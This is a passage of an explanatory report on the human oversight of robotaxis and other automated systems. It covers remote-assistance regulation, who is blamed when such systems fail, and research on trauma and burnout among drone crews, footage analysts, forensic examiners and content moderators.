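Article 14 requires conditions that should help people oversee a system, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since training people about it did not reduce missed events in the flight-simulator experiments.

California's 30-second rule has a similar gap. A company can easily prove that someone answered the phone in time, but the rule doesn't measure how long that person then takes to get a car out of an ambulance's way. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) dates the emergency provisions, which address the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the blackout, to 1 July 2026. State law also requires the person who answers the emergency line to have "situational awareness of all autonomous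 vehicles on public roads", which nobody can have for thousands of cars at once.

Regulators could test how accurately agents answer questions. To show with 95 percent confidence that agents get fewer than one answer in 1,000 wrong, a company would need them to answer about 3,000 test questions in a row without a mistake. Split among 70 agents, that is about 43 questions each, which would take a little over 20 minutes at 30 seconds a question. The company would have to repeat the test for each important type of question and hide the test questions among real ones, since people take more care when they know they are being tested.

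### Standards, and Koopman's objection

Voluntary standards have already shaped the law. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department rewrote its definitions of remote driver and remote assistant to match SAE J3016, an engineering standard, after companies complained that its draft didn't fit industry practice.

Shi and colleagues compare the SAE standard with BSI Flex 1887, a 2024 guide from Britain's national standards body on the human side of remote operation. The British guide defines a remote driver as someone outside the vehicle, while SAE's definition also covers someone steering from the back seat with a separate controller. The difference could matter legally, but neither definition establishes whether a remote worker can do the job well.

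The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on remote assistance in November 2023. The guidance supports the companies' position that the computer remains in charge. Markey complained that it doesn't identify the safety risks that remote assistance could introduce.

Koopman regards a remote assistant's answers as safety decisions, and he objects that the industry's position leaves nobody accountable for them. He imagines an untrained worker in Central America, hurried by a call timer, who tells a robotaxi in Oklahoma that a pedestrian is a shadow. The robotaxi then kills the pedestrian. Koopman concludes that "literally nobody" would be responsible for the death, because Oklahoma law holds the software responsible for traffic violations and the company has told the worker that safety isn't their job.

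This goes too far as a description of civil law, because the victim's family could still sue the company. He is right about punishment, though, since a court can't fine or jail software. He wants the law to hold the manufacturer responsible unless a remote person had full control of the car's movement. He would also require companies to log who handled each request and to keep remote workers within the courts' jurisdiction.

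### Does the blame fall on the nearest human?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish predicted a different outcome, in which the law makes it too easy to blame a person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, she argues that when a whole automated system fails, people may blame a human who had limited control over it. She compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

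One of Madeleine Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused on their mistakes, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice for such an emergency. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* reports that Elish traces the problem to the law, which still tends to look for one person at fault even though control is now spread among many people and machines.

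The safety driver is the only party convicted of a crime over the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

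Her case fits the theory less well on the question of control, because she sat behind the wheel with a clear view of the road and chose to stream a television show. Her conviction was defensible. But the case supports Elish in another respect, because only the driver was held criminally responsible, although Uber had made a lapse like hers more likely by cutting the crew to one person and more dangerous by switching off Volvo's automatic braking.

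So far, no one is known to have been criminally charged over two remote-assistance errors, the mistaken command that sent a Waymo car through a red light in 2024 and the "No" in Austin. The workers remain anonymous, so the public can't blame them, but they may still be penalized within the company because Waymo has a policy of decertifying agents after a mistake.

After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Cruise lost its California driverless permits and agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, a $500,000 fine to settle a federal criminal case, and $112,500 in California. The fines punished Cruise for leaving information out of its reports and statements to officials, not for building a car that moved before a remote worker could look.

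Until 2026, California's motor vehicle department could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it had acted against only two companies, according to an Assembly committee. The department can now also limit a fleet's size, hours or roads, which makes it more likely to respond to smaller failures. Police can send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, but the committee found that the notice carries no set penalty. A human driver would get a fine and, after enough violations, lose their license.

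An essay on AIhub extends Elish's argument to credit, pointing out that people in these jobs quietly prevent many failures and that the public attributes the resulting reliability to the AI. Robotaxi companies won't say how often their staff step in, so nobody outside can tell how much of the cars' safety record is due to the staff.

### The case for partial responsibility

Remote workers should still bear some responsibility. Their answers can put people in danger, and a rule that excused every mistake would also excuse a worker who was drunk or who approved requests without looking. Other remote jobs already carry such responsibility. As Markey pointed out in his letters, aircraft dispatchers never touch the controls, but they belong to a regulated profession and decide on a flight's route and altitude jointly with the captain.

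A worker's share of the blame should depend on what they could have done. If the Austin worker had a clear, current picture of the flashing lights and enough time to look, answering "No" was careless. If passing cars hid the lights and the screen offered only "Yes" and "No", the people who designed the question bear most of the blame. In its advice on remote driving, the Law Commission similarly says that a remote driver should not be prosecuted for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

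Courts can draw that line only if they know what the remote assistant saw. California's sections on remote staff require companies to record which requests each assistant is trained to handle, but not what was on the screen or how long the assistant looked at it. Without those records, a company could blame an assistant for missing something that never appeared on the screen, and a careless assistant could falsely claim that a visible hazard was never shown.

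## What does watching killing on a live feed do to operators?

Most of the evidence concerns the crews of armed military drones. They watch people for hours or even months, and sometimes kill them. They also work long, rotating shifts and drive home afterward. Several of these things could cause distress, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of watching from the effects of killing or too little sleep.

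Stress among crews of unarmed drones gives some indication of how monitoring alone affects people. US Air Force researchers surveyed more than 800 drone crew members between 2009 and 2011, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They found high stress in 48 percent of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance aircraft, and 41 percent of those on the armed Predator and Reaper. Firing weapons can't explain the Global Hawk figure. Across all three aircraft, stress had more to do with long, erratic schedules than with combat.

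A person who monitors feeds on similar shifts will therefore probably face similar exhaustion, even without firing a weapon. Trauma symptoms are much harder to predict. A robotaxi agent may see one fatal crash in a career, whereas a drone crew may see many deaths. But an agent who approved the car's last maneuver before a crash might feel responsible for it, and drone crews who feel responsible for a death are more likely to have symptoms.

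### How common is PTSD among drone crews?

Two of the main studies, *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) and *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), used questionnaires to look for PTSD symptoms in US Air Force crews. *Psychiatric News* (2013) describes a comparison of diagnoses among Air Force pilots. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) examined soldiers' medical records. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* surveyed British crews.

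| Study | People studied | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 Air Force drone crew members | Anonymous questionnaire | Published rates of 10–18% for troops back from deployment | 4.3% met PTSD symptom criteria |
| *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* | 715 Air Force drone personnel who had witnessed a traumatic event live | Symptom criteria | Personnel with different hours and experiences | 6.15% met PTSD symptom criteria |
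| Psychiatric News | 709 Air Force drone pilots, 2003–2011 | Diagnoses in medical records | 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft | No significant difference |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 enlisted Army drone operators, 2012–2014 | Diagnoses in medical records | 675,692 other enlisted soldiers | 3.3% diagnosed with PTSD, against 6.9% |
| *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* | British drone crews | Questionnaire | Other groups in the British military | No probable PTSD, but 30% had milder symptoms likely to impair their work |

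The 4.3 percent figure comes from crew members' ratings of how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month because of a stressful military experience. To meet the criteria, they had to report at least moderate trouble with one symptom of intrusion (such as disturbing memories), three of avoidance or numbness, and two of heightened arousal. Of the 1,084 who answered, 47 met the criteria.

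The later figure of 6.15 percent doesn't show that crews' health got worse. Everyone in the 2019 study had witnessed at least one traumatic event, while the earlier survey included people who may never have seen one. If 30 percent of a unit had seen no such event and had no symptoms, a rate of 6.15 percent among the rest would be 4.3 percent of the whole unit. The two studies also used different editions of the psychiatric manual that defines PTSD.

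The scoring rule can change the result even more. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2012 survey of 1,094 crew members. Their ages and working hours match those in the 4.3 percent study so closely that the two papers almost certainly analyze the same survey. But this paper counted only people who scored at least 50 out of 85 on the symptom list, which gave a rate of 1.6 percent (17 people) from nearly the same set of answers.

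In a 2010 survey, 5 percent of drone crews scored 50 or more, compared with 2 percent of airmen in noncombat jobs at the same base. By 2012, the figure for drone crews had fallen to 1.6 percent. This may reflect real improvement, since the Air Force had made mental-health care easier to reach since 2010. But the 2010 researchers handed out paper forms to groups of operators, while the 2012 survey was online, which may also have affected the answers.

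The Army result is reassuring, but less so than it looks. Drone operators were younger than other soldiers and had much higher aptitude scores, and people with higher scores had fewer PTSD diagnoses. After adjusting for these and other differences, Nelson and colleagues still found a 34 percent lower risk of diagnosis among drone operators. They also adjusted for how recently each soldier had deployed, but not for what happened on the deployment, which may have been very different for a drone operator and an infantryman who came home in the same month. The operators' risk was lower than that of other soldiers in an army at war, so the comparison doesn't show that their work was harmless.

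Exhaustion is far more common than PTSD. WNCW's *High Levels Of 'Burnout' In U.S. Drone Pilots* (2011) reported that in an early Air Force survey, 29 percent of drone pilots were burned out and 17 percent had enough distress to affect their work and families. The British survey found no probable cases of PTSD, but 70 percent of respondents said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. About 41 percent reported potentially hazardous drinking, 20 percent had moderate symptoms of depression, and 10 percent had moderate or severe anxiety. The British crews were at no greater risk of mental-health problems than other groups in the military. However, few comparable studies had measured impaired functioning, so the 70 percent figure has no good benchmark.

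A 2026 review in BMJ Military Health covered 14 studies from Britain, the United States, Australia, Italy and Israel. Báo Mới's *Vết thương vô hình sau những trận chiến UAV*, a Vietnamese news report that draws on The Telegraph, says that 25 to 37 percent of operators had severe emotional exhaustion and 13 to 16 percent were in psychological distress. In two surveys, 4.4 percent and 8 percent of operators reported suicidal thoughts. The British figures on impairment and on PTSD symptoms come from the same survey, so they don't corroborate each other, although Báo Mới presents them as the results of separate studies.

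Findings differ on how drone crews' mental health compares with that of other aircrew. A 2023 review led by the psychiatry researcher Seth Norrholm concluded that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms than crews of crewed aircraft, according to Military Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). The 2013 comparison found no significant difference in diagnoses. Both findings can be true if drone crews have more symptoms but don't take them to a doctor.

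### Why surveys and medical records disagree

The Air Force's records showed PTSD in fewer than 1 percent of its drone operators, while the anonymous survey found symptoms of it in 4.3 percent. A case appears in the records only if an operator seeks help, describes the symptoms honestly and receives a diagnosis. The survey also counts operators who have told nobody about their symptoms.

Pilots have a strong reason not to report mental-health problems. An Air Force pilot with a mental-health diagnosis can't fly until treatment has succeeded and the service has granted a waiver, and may still have to wait three months to a year. Crew members may also worry about their security clearances, and ridicule could discourage them further. When the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators in 2013, other troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", Military Times reports.

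Air Force records from October 2003 to June 2019 fit this explanation. After adjustment for age, sex, race and number of deployments, drone pilots had a 56 percent lower rate of mental-health and behavioral diagnoses than personnel in other Air Force jobs. The sensor operators and intelligence coordinators who watched the same feeds beside them had about the same overall rate as other personnel, but a 32 percent higher rate of PTSD diagnoses. In the anonymous survey, the gap between these enlisted crew members and the pilots was small enough to be due to chance.

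Some pilots are therefore probably hiding symptoms. The rest of the gap may exist because pilots have to pass stricter health checks than their crews do. The same records also qualify the 2013 finding. Pilots of crewed aircraft had a rate 69 percent below other personnel's, which implies that drone pilots were diagnosed about 40 percent more often than pilots of crewed aircraft. The newer data included nearly four times as many drone pilots, which makes a difference of that size easier to detect.

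All three groups had higher rates of sleep disorders than other Air Force personnel. Drone pilots had the highest rate, 32 percent above that of other personnel. Rotating shifts are an obvious cause. Pilots may also feel safer telling a doctor that they can't sleep than explaining why.

Nelson and colleagues found a similar hint in the Army. Drone operators were 35 percent less likely than other soldiers to be screened for PTSD, but those who were screened had about the same adjusted scores as other soldiers. This may mean that fewer operators needed screening, or that they had to be more visibly unwell or more willing to talk before anyone gave them the questionnaire. The researchers accept that operators may play down their symptoms to stay on duty.

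Anonymous surveys have their own faults. Only 49 percent of the Air Force crews responded. If none of the others met the PTSD criteria, the true rate would be about 2.1 percent, and if they were twice as likely as respondents to meet them, it would be about 6.5 percent. Ordinary tiredness can also look like trauma on a questionnaire. Among crew members who did not meet the PTSD criteria, 32 percent reported at least moderate trouble sleeping, which counts as an arousal symptom, but rotating night shifts also disrupt sleep.

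The questionnaire also had no question about which event caused the symptoms. About a quarter of the respondents had been on combat deployments with crewed aircraft, such as gunships and rescue helicopters, before they joined drone units, so some of their bad memories may have been unrelated to drones. A clinical interview could identify such cases, but Chappelle and colleagues did not interview anyone. The figure of under 1 percent is best read as the share of operators whom doctors had identified, and 4.3 percent as the share of respondents who needed further assessment.

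### Which parts of the job cause distress?

The strongest evidence of harm to operators concerns bystander deaths. In the 2019 Air Force study, the number of events in which bystanders died helped to predict who met the PTSD criteria, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). A crew that kills an armed fighter can usually take comfort in believing that the strike protected somebody. The crew that watched the convoy in Uruzgan did not have that comfort once they saw women in bright clothing on the screen.

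Personnel who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death were also more likely to have symptoms. This result is harder to interpret, because the edition of the psychiatric manual the researchers used lists persistent, distorted blame of oneself or others among the symptoms of PTSD. Guilt may help cause the disorder or be part of it. However, Chappelle and colleagues cite a similar finding from a study of more than 2,700 ground soldiers, in which those who believed they had killed, or were responsible for killing, had more PTSD symptoms.

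Many writers blame the crews' long familiarity with their targets. Norrholm told Military Times that crews may track a person for weeks, months or even years. They see the target eat with family and play soccer, and may then be ordered to kill that person the next day. Colonel Kent McDonald, who helped run the early Air Force survey, said killing people or watching them die made some crew members rethink parts of their lives. He called this an "existential crisis", WNCW reports.

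This explanation is plausible but almost untested. The surveys recorded how long crew members had been in the job but not how long they had watched the person who died. Those with more than two years in their post were 2.6 times as likely to meet the PTSD criteria, but they had also worked more night shifts and probably seen more strikes of every kind. A proper test would compare crews who struck after weeks of observation with crews who struck within minutes of finding a target. Familiarity might also help some crews by making them surer they had the right person.

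Seeing the aftermath of a strike is another possible cause. A fighter pilot usually leaves after dropping a bomb, while a drone crew may keep watching to count the dead and look for survivors. In the later Air Force records, drone pilots seem to get somewhat more diagnoses than pilots of crewed aircraft. But the two jobs differ in too many other ways, including physical danger and working hours, for the gap in diagnoses to establish the cause.

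Watching without being able to help may be even worse. A drone can be overhead when the enemy ambushes friendly troops, and its crew may have no weapon left or no permission to fire. Army operators often work directly for a ground unit, so they may know the soldiers they see die. In principle this could cause moral injury, which can follow from failing to prevent a wrong. None of the main surveys separated people who could do nothing from people who had a choice. This is a serious gap for robotaxi agents, because an agent who joins a feed after a crash may only be able to call an ambulance and watch.

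Long hours are the most consistent predictor. In the study that reported the 4.3 percent figure, crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to meet the PTSD criteria and about four times as likely to score 50 or more, though the second estimate is based on only 17 high scorers. In the 2019 study, personnel who worked those hours also had higher odds of meeting the criteria.

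It isn't clear why operators who work longer hours are at higher risk. They watch more footage, so they may be affected by seeing more deaths. Exhaustion could also explain it, since it produces some of the same symptoms. Working hours and time in the job together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in who met the criteria.

When researchers asked crews in 2010 and 2012 to name their main sources of stress, they listed too few staff, long hours and rotating shifts, but not combat, in both years. Their answers are good evidence about daily stress but poor evidence about trauma, because an operator works night shifts every month and may see a child die once in a career. The shifts will come to mind first even if the child's death does more lasting damage. Chappelle and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that any particular operator finds combat easy.

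The last proposed cause is going home the same day. The think tank RAND ran 28 focus groups with about 180 Air Force personnel. Some said it was hard to go from a mission to hugging their children, according to Motherboard. They also said secrecy rules kept them from discussing their work with friends or family. A drone operator in Nevada may have nobody at home who is allowed to hear about the day, unlike a soldier in Afghanistan, who lives among people who have been through the same things.

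In 2010, crews named the daily switch between war and family life as a main stressor. By 2012, extra administrative work had replaced it in their top four. Many people also recover at home, so going home each night could harm one operator and help another. According to Norrholm's review, researchers do not yet understand the long-term effects of this "whiplash" well. Nobody appears to have compared crews who go home each night with crews who do the same missions but live on base for several months.

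### The 2026 study of moral injury

PTSD questionnaires can miss people who feel no fear but can't forgive themselves. The best recent evidence on this group comes from *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), which Air Force psychologists presented in August 2026. It analyzed answers from about 375 active-duty members of the drone force.

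The questionnaire covered 16 kinds of event that people can experience through a feed. The researchers sorted these into six groups: noncombatants, friendly forces, enemy forces, acts of violence, the use of weapons, and a sense of responsibility for what happened. A second set of questions covered three types of morally troubling experience: witnessing wrongs, committing them, and betrayal. Participants also rated how much support they got from colleagues and leaders.

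The researchers then paired each of the 16 events with each of the two kinds of support and analyzed every pair against four outcomes (the three types of moral injury and an overall score), for a total of 128 analyses. In each one, they tested whether people who had seen the event more often reported more moral injury, whether people with more support reported less, and whether support weakened the link between the event and the injury. If a supportive commander softens the effect of seeing a civilian die, the third test should detect it.

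What people had seen mattered about twice as much as the support they had. Events that involved noncombatants and events that left people feeling responsible had the strongest links to moral injury, especially to the feeling of having witnessed something wrong. This agrees with the 2019 finding on bystander deaths, although the two studies measured different kinds of harm. The result is also the most relevant one for people who only monitor, because they can witness a wrong without having fired a weapon.

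Support from leaders had its clearest effect on feelings of betrayal. This is to be expected, because one item on the scale is about feeling betrayed by leaders the person once trusted. People who report that feeling are unlikely to rate those leaders as supportive.

The evidence that support protects people from the effects of an event is weaker. With 128 tests and the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone should produce about six significant results. The actual number was two to three times that, so between a third and a half of the apparent effects could be flukes. Leader support changed the effect of events involving noncombatants, but it was not always protective. In some analyses, the effect of support varied with how much a person had seen.

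Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mixed results. People with close ties to colleagues may be more afraid of letting them down, and maintaining those ties takes energy. The worst affected may also have left the force already, which would make the most exposed people look healthier than they should.

Another limitation is that the scale records only whether people believe they saw, did or suffered something that broke their moral code. It doesn't measure how long the guilt lasts or whether it disrupts their lives, which is what distinguishes moral injury from a bad memory. Someone who has often seen noncombatants harmed is also more likely to report having witnessed something wrong, so part of the link may come from asking about the same event twice. The study identifies which events trouble crews the most, but it doesn't show how many crew members suffer lasting harm.

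### Crews who report little distress

Most drone operators do not report serious symptoms. Even in the anonymous survey, almost 96 percent of respondents didn't meet the PTSD criteria, and about nine in ten fell below the threshold for high distress. Selection may explain some of this, because the Air Force says it tries to recruit emotionally well-adjusted people for the work. Nelson and colleagues consider the theory that operators come to see killing as a video game, with each death affecting them less than the last. Their data can't test this, because healthy and numb operators would look the same in the records.

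For one Ukrainian veteran, the screen created little distance. "You don't feel like it's a computer game," he told researchers for Veteran Hub's *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (2026). He described flying over houses, ravines and rivers as though he had taken off himself, with wings in place of legs.

Some operators say the screen distances them from the killing. The Kyiv Independent's *'You try not to look at the face'* draws on interviews with six former Ukrainian drone pilots, some of whom had watched about ten Russian soldiers die in a day. Some saw killing as work that had to be done, while others took pride in every kill. Dmytro Havinskyi, who had also served in the infantry, said the video acted as a filter that made a death easier to process. Serhii, a 26-year-old who believes he killed about 130 people, said the screen had spared him the smell of corpses and the screams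 of the dying.

Their accounts do include some distress. Havinskyi made it a rule never to look at a soldier's face before a strike. He said he was usually fine the next day but had realized that "something is still lingering somewhere inside me". War stories can bring the memories back. Serhii sometimes compares his 130 kills with the 300 to 400 people who live in the village where he was born. Neither man had followed a target's family life for months, so a death on a screen can be hard to forget even without long familiarity with the target.

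The pilots' targets may help to explain why most of them cope. The pilots were describing attacks on soldiers of an invading army, and the American research ties moral injury most closely to the deaths of noncombatants. They were also comparing their work with the infantry's, and a job can be easier than fighting in a trench and still do harm.

Unlike American crews, Ukrainian pilots are also often in physical danger themselves. Small attack drones have a short range, so their pilots generally work close enough to the front for the enemy to find and attack them. Moving back offers limited protection. In Military Health System's *Beyond the battlefield* (2025), a speaker describes Ukrainian troops who thought their positions were safe until drones wounded them. Robotaxi agents and drone operators in Nevada face only deaths on the screen, but a Ukrainian pilot with nightmares may be reliving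 one of those, an attack on the pilot's own position, or earlier service in the infantry.

Six interviews also cannot show how common any reaction is. People who agree to talk to a reporter may be coping better than those who refuse, or may have more they want to say. According to a reserve officer's article carried by Adevărul's *Sindromul „cerului sfâșiat”*, there is no representative study of the mental health of Ukraine's attack-drone crews, although the full-scale war is in its fifth year.

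Peter Lee, a University of Portsmouth professor who has studied British Reaper crews, told Kyiv Independent that the effects of trauma can appear in pilots years later. The American medical records are a poor test of this because Nelson and colleagues followed soldiers for an average of about two and a half years, and only while they were in the Army. An operator who left in 2014 and fell ill in 2018 would count as healthy.

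### The study that Congress ordered

The US defense act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to study drone crews' mental health. The study must compare their rates of PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury with those of aircrew on conventional combat missions. It must also examine shift work, lost sleep, isolation, and exposure to civilian casualties. The report to Congress is due in December 2026, according to Military Times, and the results must be unclassified (DefenseScoop, 2025).

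The study also covers people who analyze drone footage, as Task & Purpose points out. It could therefore be more useful than earlier studies for people who watch violence without taking part in it, but only if the Pentagon reports results for these analysts separately from those for crews who fire weapons. To isolate the effect of watching violence, the study would also need a comparison group of people who work the same night shifts but see nothing violent on their screens. The reported requirements don't mention such a group.

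## What does reviewing recorded deaths and injuries do to people?

Analysts of drone footage may see the same death twice, first live and then on a recording. In *Fortifying Remote Warriors* (2019), Tyler Tennies, an Air Force captain, writes that analysts have to watch every second of a rape or beheading so they don't miss a critical detail. They then review the video closely and write a report. A robotaxi company's crash investigators usually only review recordings and write reports, so studies of live watching may not apply to them.

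### Who does this work?

After a strike, imagery analysts count the dead and look for civilians among them. In 2017 a Washington Post reporter spent a shift with a team of analysts in Virginia for an article that Jewish World Review republished. One analyst, a staff sergeant named Courtney, had been on the job for only a few months when she found Islamic State fighters shooting into a ditch packed with about 50 unarmed men. American planes attacked the fighters, and she then had to count the bodies. Analysts like her typically see a strike or a killing every two to three weeks.

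When a robotaxi or delivery robot hits someone, the company's engineers and safety staff examine its video and sensor data. Government investigators, insurers and lawyers may later watch the same recording. Camera-room staff search old footage after an assault, police supervisors check body-camera video of shootings, and forensic examiners search seized phones for evidence. Some of these people see a death on screen every week and others once in several years, so the rate of illness in one job is a poor guide to the rate in another.

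### What a recording changes

A reviewer can't save anyone, because the event is over. This removes the time pressure that a live supervisor feels. The reviewer can also pause the video, turn off the sound or take a break.

Careful review means looking more closely and for longer. A 20-second crash video at 30 frames a second contains 600 frames. An investigator who studies each frame for five seconds spends 50 minutes on a crash that a live viewer saw once. *A behavioral health needs assessment and general psychological well-being* (Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar, 2025) describes police examiners who enhance recordings to identify the people in them, and who may have to watch a killing repeatedly to do it.

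*A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) offers a theory to help explain how such work could cause harm. The theory builds on the idea that intrusive memories come from sights and sounds that a person has stored without placing them properly in time and context. A similar sound, such as squealing brakes, can then bring the scene back. People are more likely to make sense of an event if it is predictable or lasts longer.

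By that reasoning, an investigator who knows what is coming and concentrates on speeds and distances may be better protected than someone who opens an unlabeled file. But the theory also links lasting symptoms to dwelling on why an event happened, which is what an investigation is meant to determine. Woodhams and Duran proposed their model to guide research and did not test it on crash reviewers.

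Reviewing an event is probably harder for somebody who took part in it. A remote agent who has to explain a crash has their own decisions to relive, unlike an outside investigator. An Air Force analyst named Kimi told NPR, in WGBH's *The warfare may be remote but the trauma is real* (2017), that she still thought about one decision a couple of years later. It had been correct, but she kept imagining the people who could have died if she had been wrong.

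### When does watching a screen count as trauma?

Under the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, a doctor can diagnose PTSD only if the patient was exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence (SAMHSA, *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD*, 2014). The patient must have experienced the event, witnessed it in person, learned that it happened to a close relative or friend, or had "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of it. Details seen through electronic media, television, movies or pictures don't count unless the exposure is work related. The revised edition keeps this rule, according to Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024).

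If a crash reviewer and a stranger with a phone watch the same video of a robotaxi killing a pedestrian, and both have nightmares for months, only the reviewer can meet the exposure requirement. The pedestrian's brother meets it without watching the video, because he has learned of a close relative's violent death.

The rule also affects live supervisors, because they don't witness crashes in person. A supervisor who sees one fatal crash in a career has not had repeated exposure, so a doctor would have to decide whether that crash was "extreme". The criteria don't define "extreme" or give a minimum number of viewings.

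Repeated exposure to other people's deaths through work meets the manual's exposure requirement, even if the viewer is not in danger. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reads the requirement too narrowly when it argues that drone operators often fail to meet it because nobody is threatening them.

To be diagnosed, a patient who meets the exposure requirement must also have several kinds of symptoms for more than a month, and the symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with work or relationships. The exposure requirement still matters to reviewers because a diagnosis can help them get treatment or compensation, and an employer can't dismiss a claim just because the worker saw everything on a monitor.

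In *Rethinking trauma in an age of total visibility*, Herz (2026) objects to excluding the public. She cites research in which media exposure had psychological effects as severe as those of direct exposure, and symptoms grew worse the longer people watched. Other specialists worry that broadening the diagnosis too far would make it meaningless. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5* notes that critics had already called the previous edition's definition of trauma too inclusive.

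There is no obvious reason a video should harm an employee more than a stranger. The rule makes more sense as a practical limit, because an employee may have to keep watching a video that a stranger could turn off.

### What studies of imagery analysts found

The most useful comparison is in *Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2012), which surveyed 411 Air Force intelligence analysts, 152 technicians who maintained the analysts' systems, and 200 airmen in support jobs at the same bases. The technicians worked in the same units as the analysts but saw much less combat on screen.

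About a quarter of the analysts had high emotional exhaustion, compared with about a tenth of the technicians. Sixteen percent of analysts and 8 percent of technicians had high overall distress. But on a PTSD checklist, 1.6 percent of analysts, 2.9 percent of technicians and 2.3 percent of the support airmen had high scores, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Prince and colleagues concluded that watching more combat led to exhaustion and distress but not to PTSD. The conclusion about PTSD is weak, because only 14 people across all three groups had high PTSD scores, six of them analysts. With so few cases, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Only about 30 percent of people in the participating units responded, so it may also have missed many of the worst affected.

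In the survey, analysts who worked 50 hours a week or more had about twice the odds of high exhaustion as those who worked less. Those who had seen or heard the most combat had nearly four times the odds of those who had seen or heard the least. But Prince and colleagues made these comparisons separately, so part of the apparent effect of combat scenes could come from long hours or night shifts. They also didn't separate live viewing from later review, although the analysts' duties included surveying the damage after strikes.

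The Air Force psychologist Alan Ogle later looked more closely at what analysts see. According to CREST's *Remote combat readiness and resiliency*, analysts with more exposure to graphic events reported more symptoms of traumatic stress and moral injury. WGBH reports that in one Air Force survey, nearly one in five analysts had witnessed a rape in the previous year, and some had witnessed more than 100 incidents of rape or torture.

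Some of the analysts' symptoms may have causes other than the footage. Van Dillen, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *A model for the assessment, care, and treatment of suicidal risk*, note that nearly half of the intelligence personnel in Ogle's study had also had potentially traumatic experiences unrelated to the footage. For example, an analyst who survived a serious car crash as a teenager might react to a crash video for reasons that have little to do with the job.

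Van Dillen and colleagues also report that health screenings in the Army's intelligence command indicated moderate to severe PTSD symptoms in more than half of soldiers. This figure isn't specific to imagery analysts, because the command's thousands of staff do many kinds of intelligence and security work. The assessment also had no comparison group from outside the command. The finding is a good reason to examine the health of the command's soldiers, but it doesn't show that footage made them ill.

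### The closest comparisons for crash reviewers

None of the studies discussed here was designed to study people who review autonomous vehicle crashes. Evidence from other groups can suggest how the work might affect these reviewers, but each group differs from them in an important way.

| Group | Similarity to crash review | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Police digital examiners | They replay and enhance recordings to establish facts | Much of their most distressing material shows child abuse |
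| Content moderators | They judge recorded violence on a screen as a job | They may get through thousands of items a day, with little time for each |
| Journalists who handle footage from the public | They check what real footage shows and whether it is genuine | They often work on wars and attacks, and decide what an audience should see |
| Volunteers in film experiments | They watch recorded scenes that can include a car crash | They watch for minutes, usually once, and have no responsibility for the result |

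Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar surveyed 94 certified American examiners. Sixteen of them, or 17 percent, scored above the cutoff on a PTSD questionnaire, and 36 percent had sought counseling for work-related stress. The questionnaire screens for PTSD but does not diagnose it. Because the sample is small, chance alone leaves a range of about 11 to 26 percent for the share above the cutoff.

The examiners' 17 percent and the analysts' 1.6 percent are not directly comparable, because the examiners' cutoff was lower relative to its scale. It was 31 on a scale from 0 to 80, less than two-fifths of the way up, while the analysts' was 50 on a scale from 17 to 85, almost halfway up. Many analysts who scored below their cutoff might have exceeded one set as low as the examiners'.

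Examiners who worked mainly on still images reported more distress than those who worked on video or audio, although movement and sound might be expected to make a recording worse. The kind of crime may explain the difference, because the survey recruited partly through a task force on crimes against children. In an earlier study that Tyagi and Seigfried-Spellar cite, at least 90 percent of examiners found evidence of child abuse stressful, a higher share than for any other kind of event. A person who reviews only traffic collisions may therefore be at lower risk than these examiners.

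Evidence on content moderators includes some clinical diagnoses. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator treated for PTSD in Barcelona. A single case can show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is.

A much larger set of diagnoses comes from Kenya, where a psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and a contractor, The Guardian reported in December 2024. A psychiatrist's assessment is better evidence about each person than a questionnaire score. But these moderators were suing over harm from their work, and the psychiatrist did not assess a comparison group, such as other Nairobi office workers or moderators who had not sued. The diagnoses are serious evidence for the court, but they can't be used to estimate how common PTSD is among moderators in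 general.

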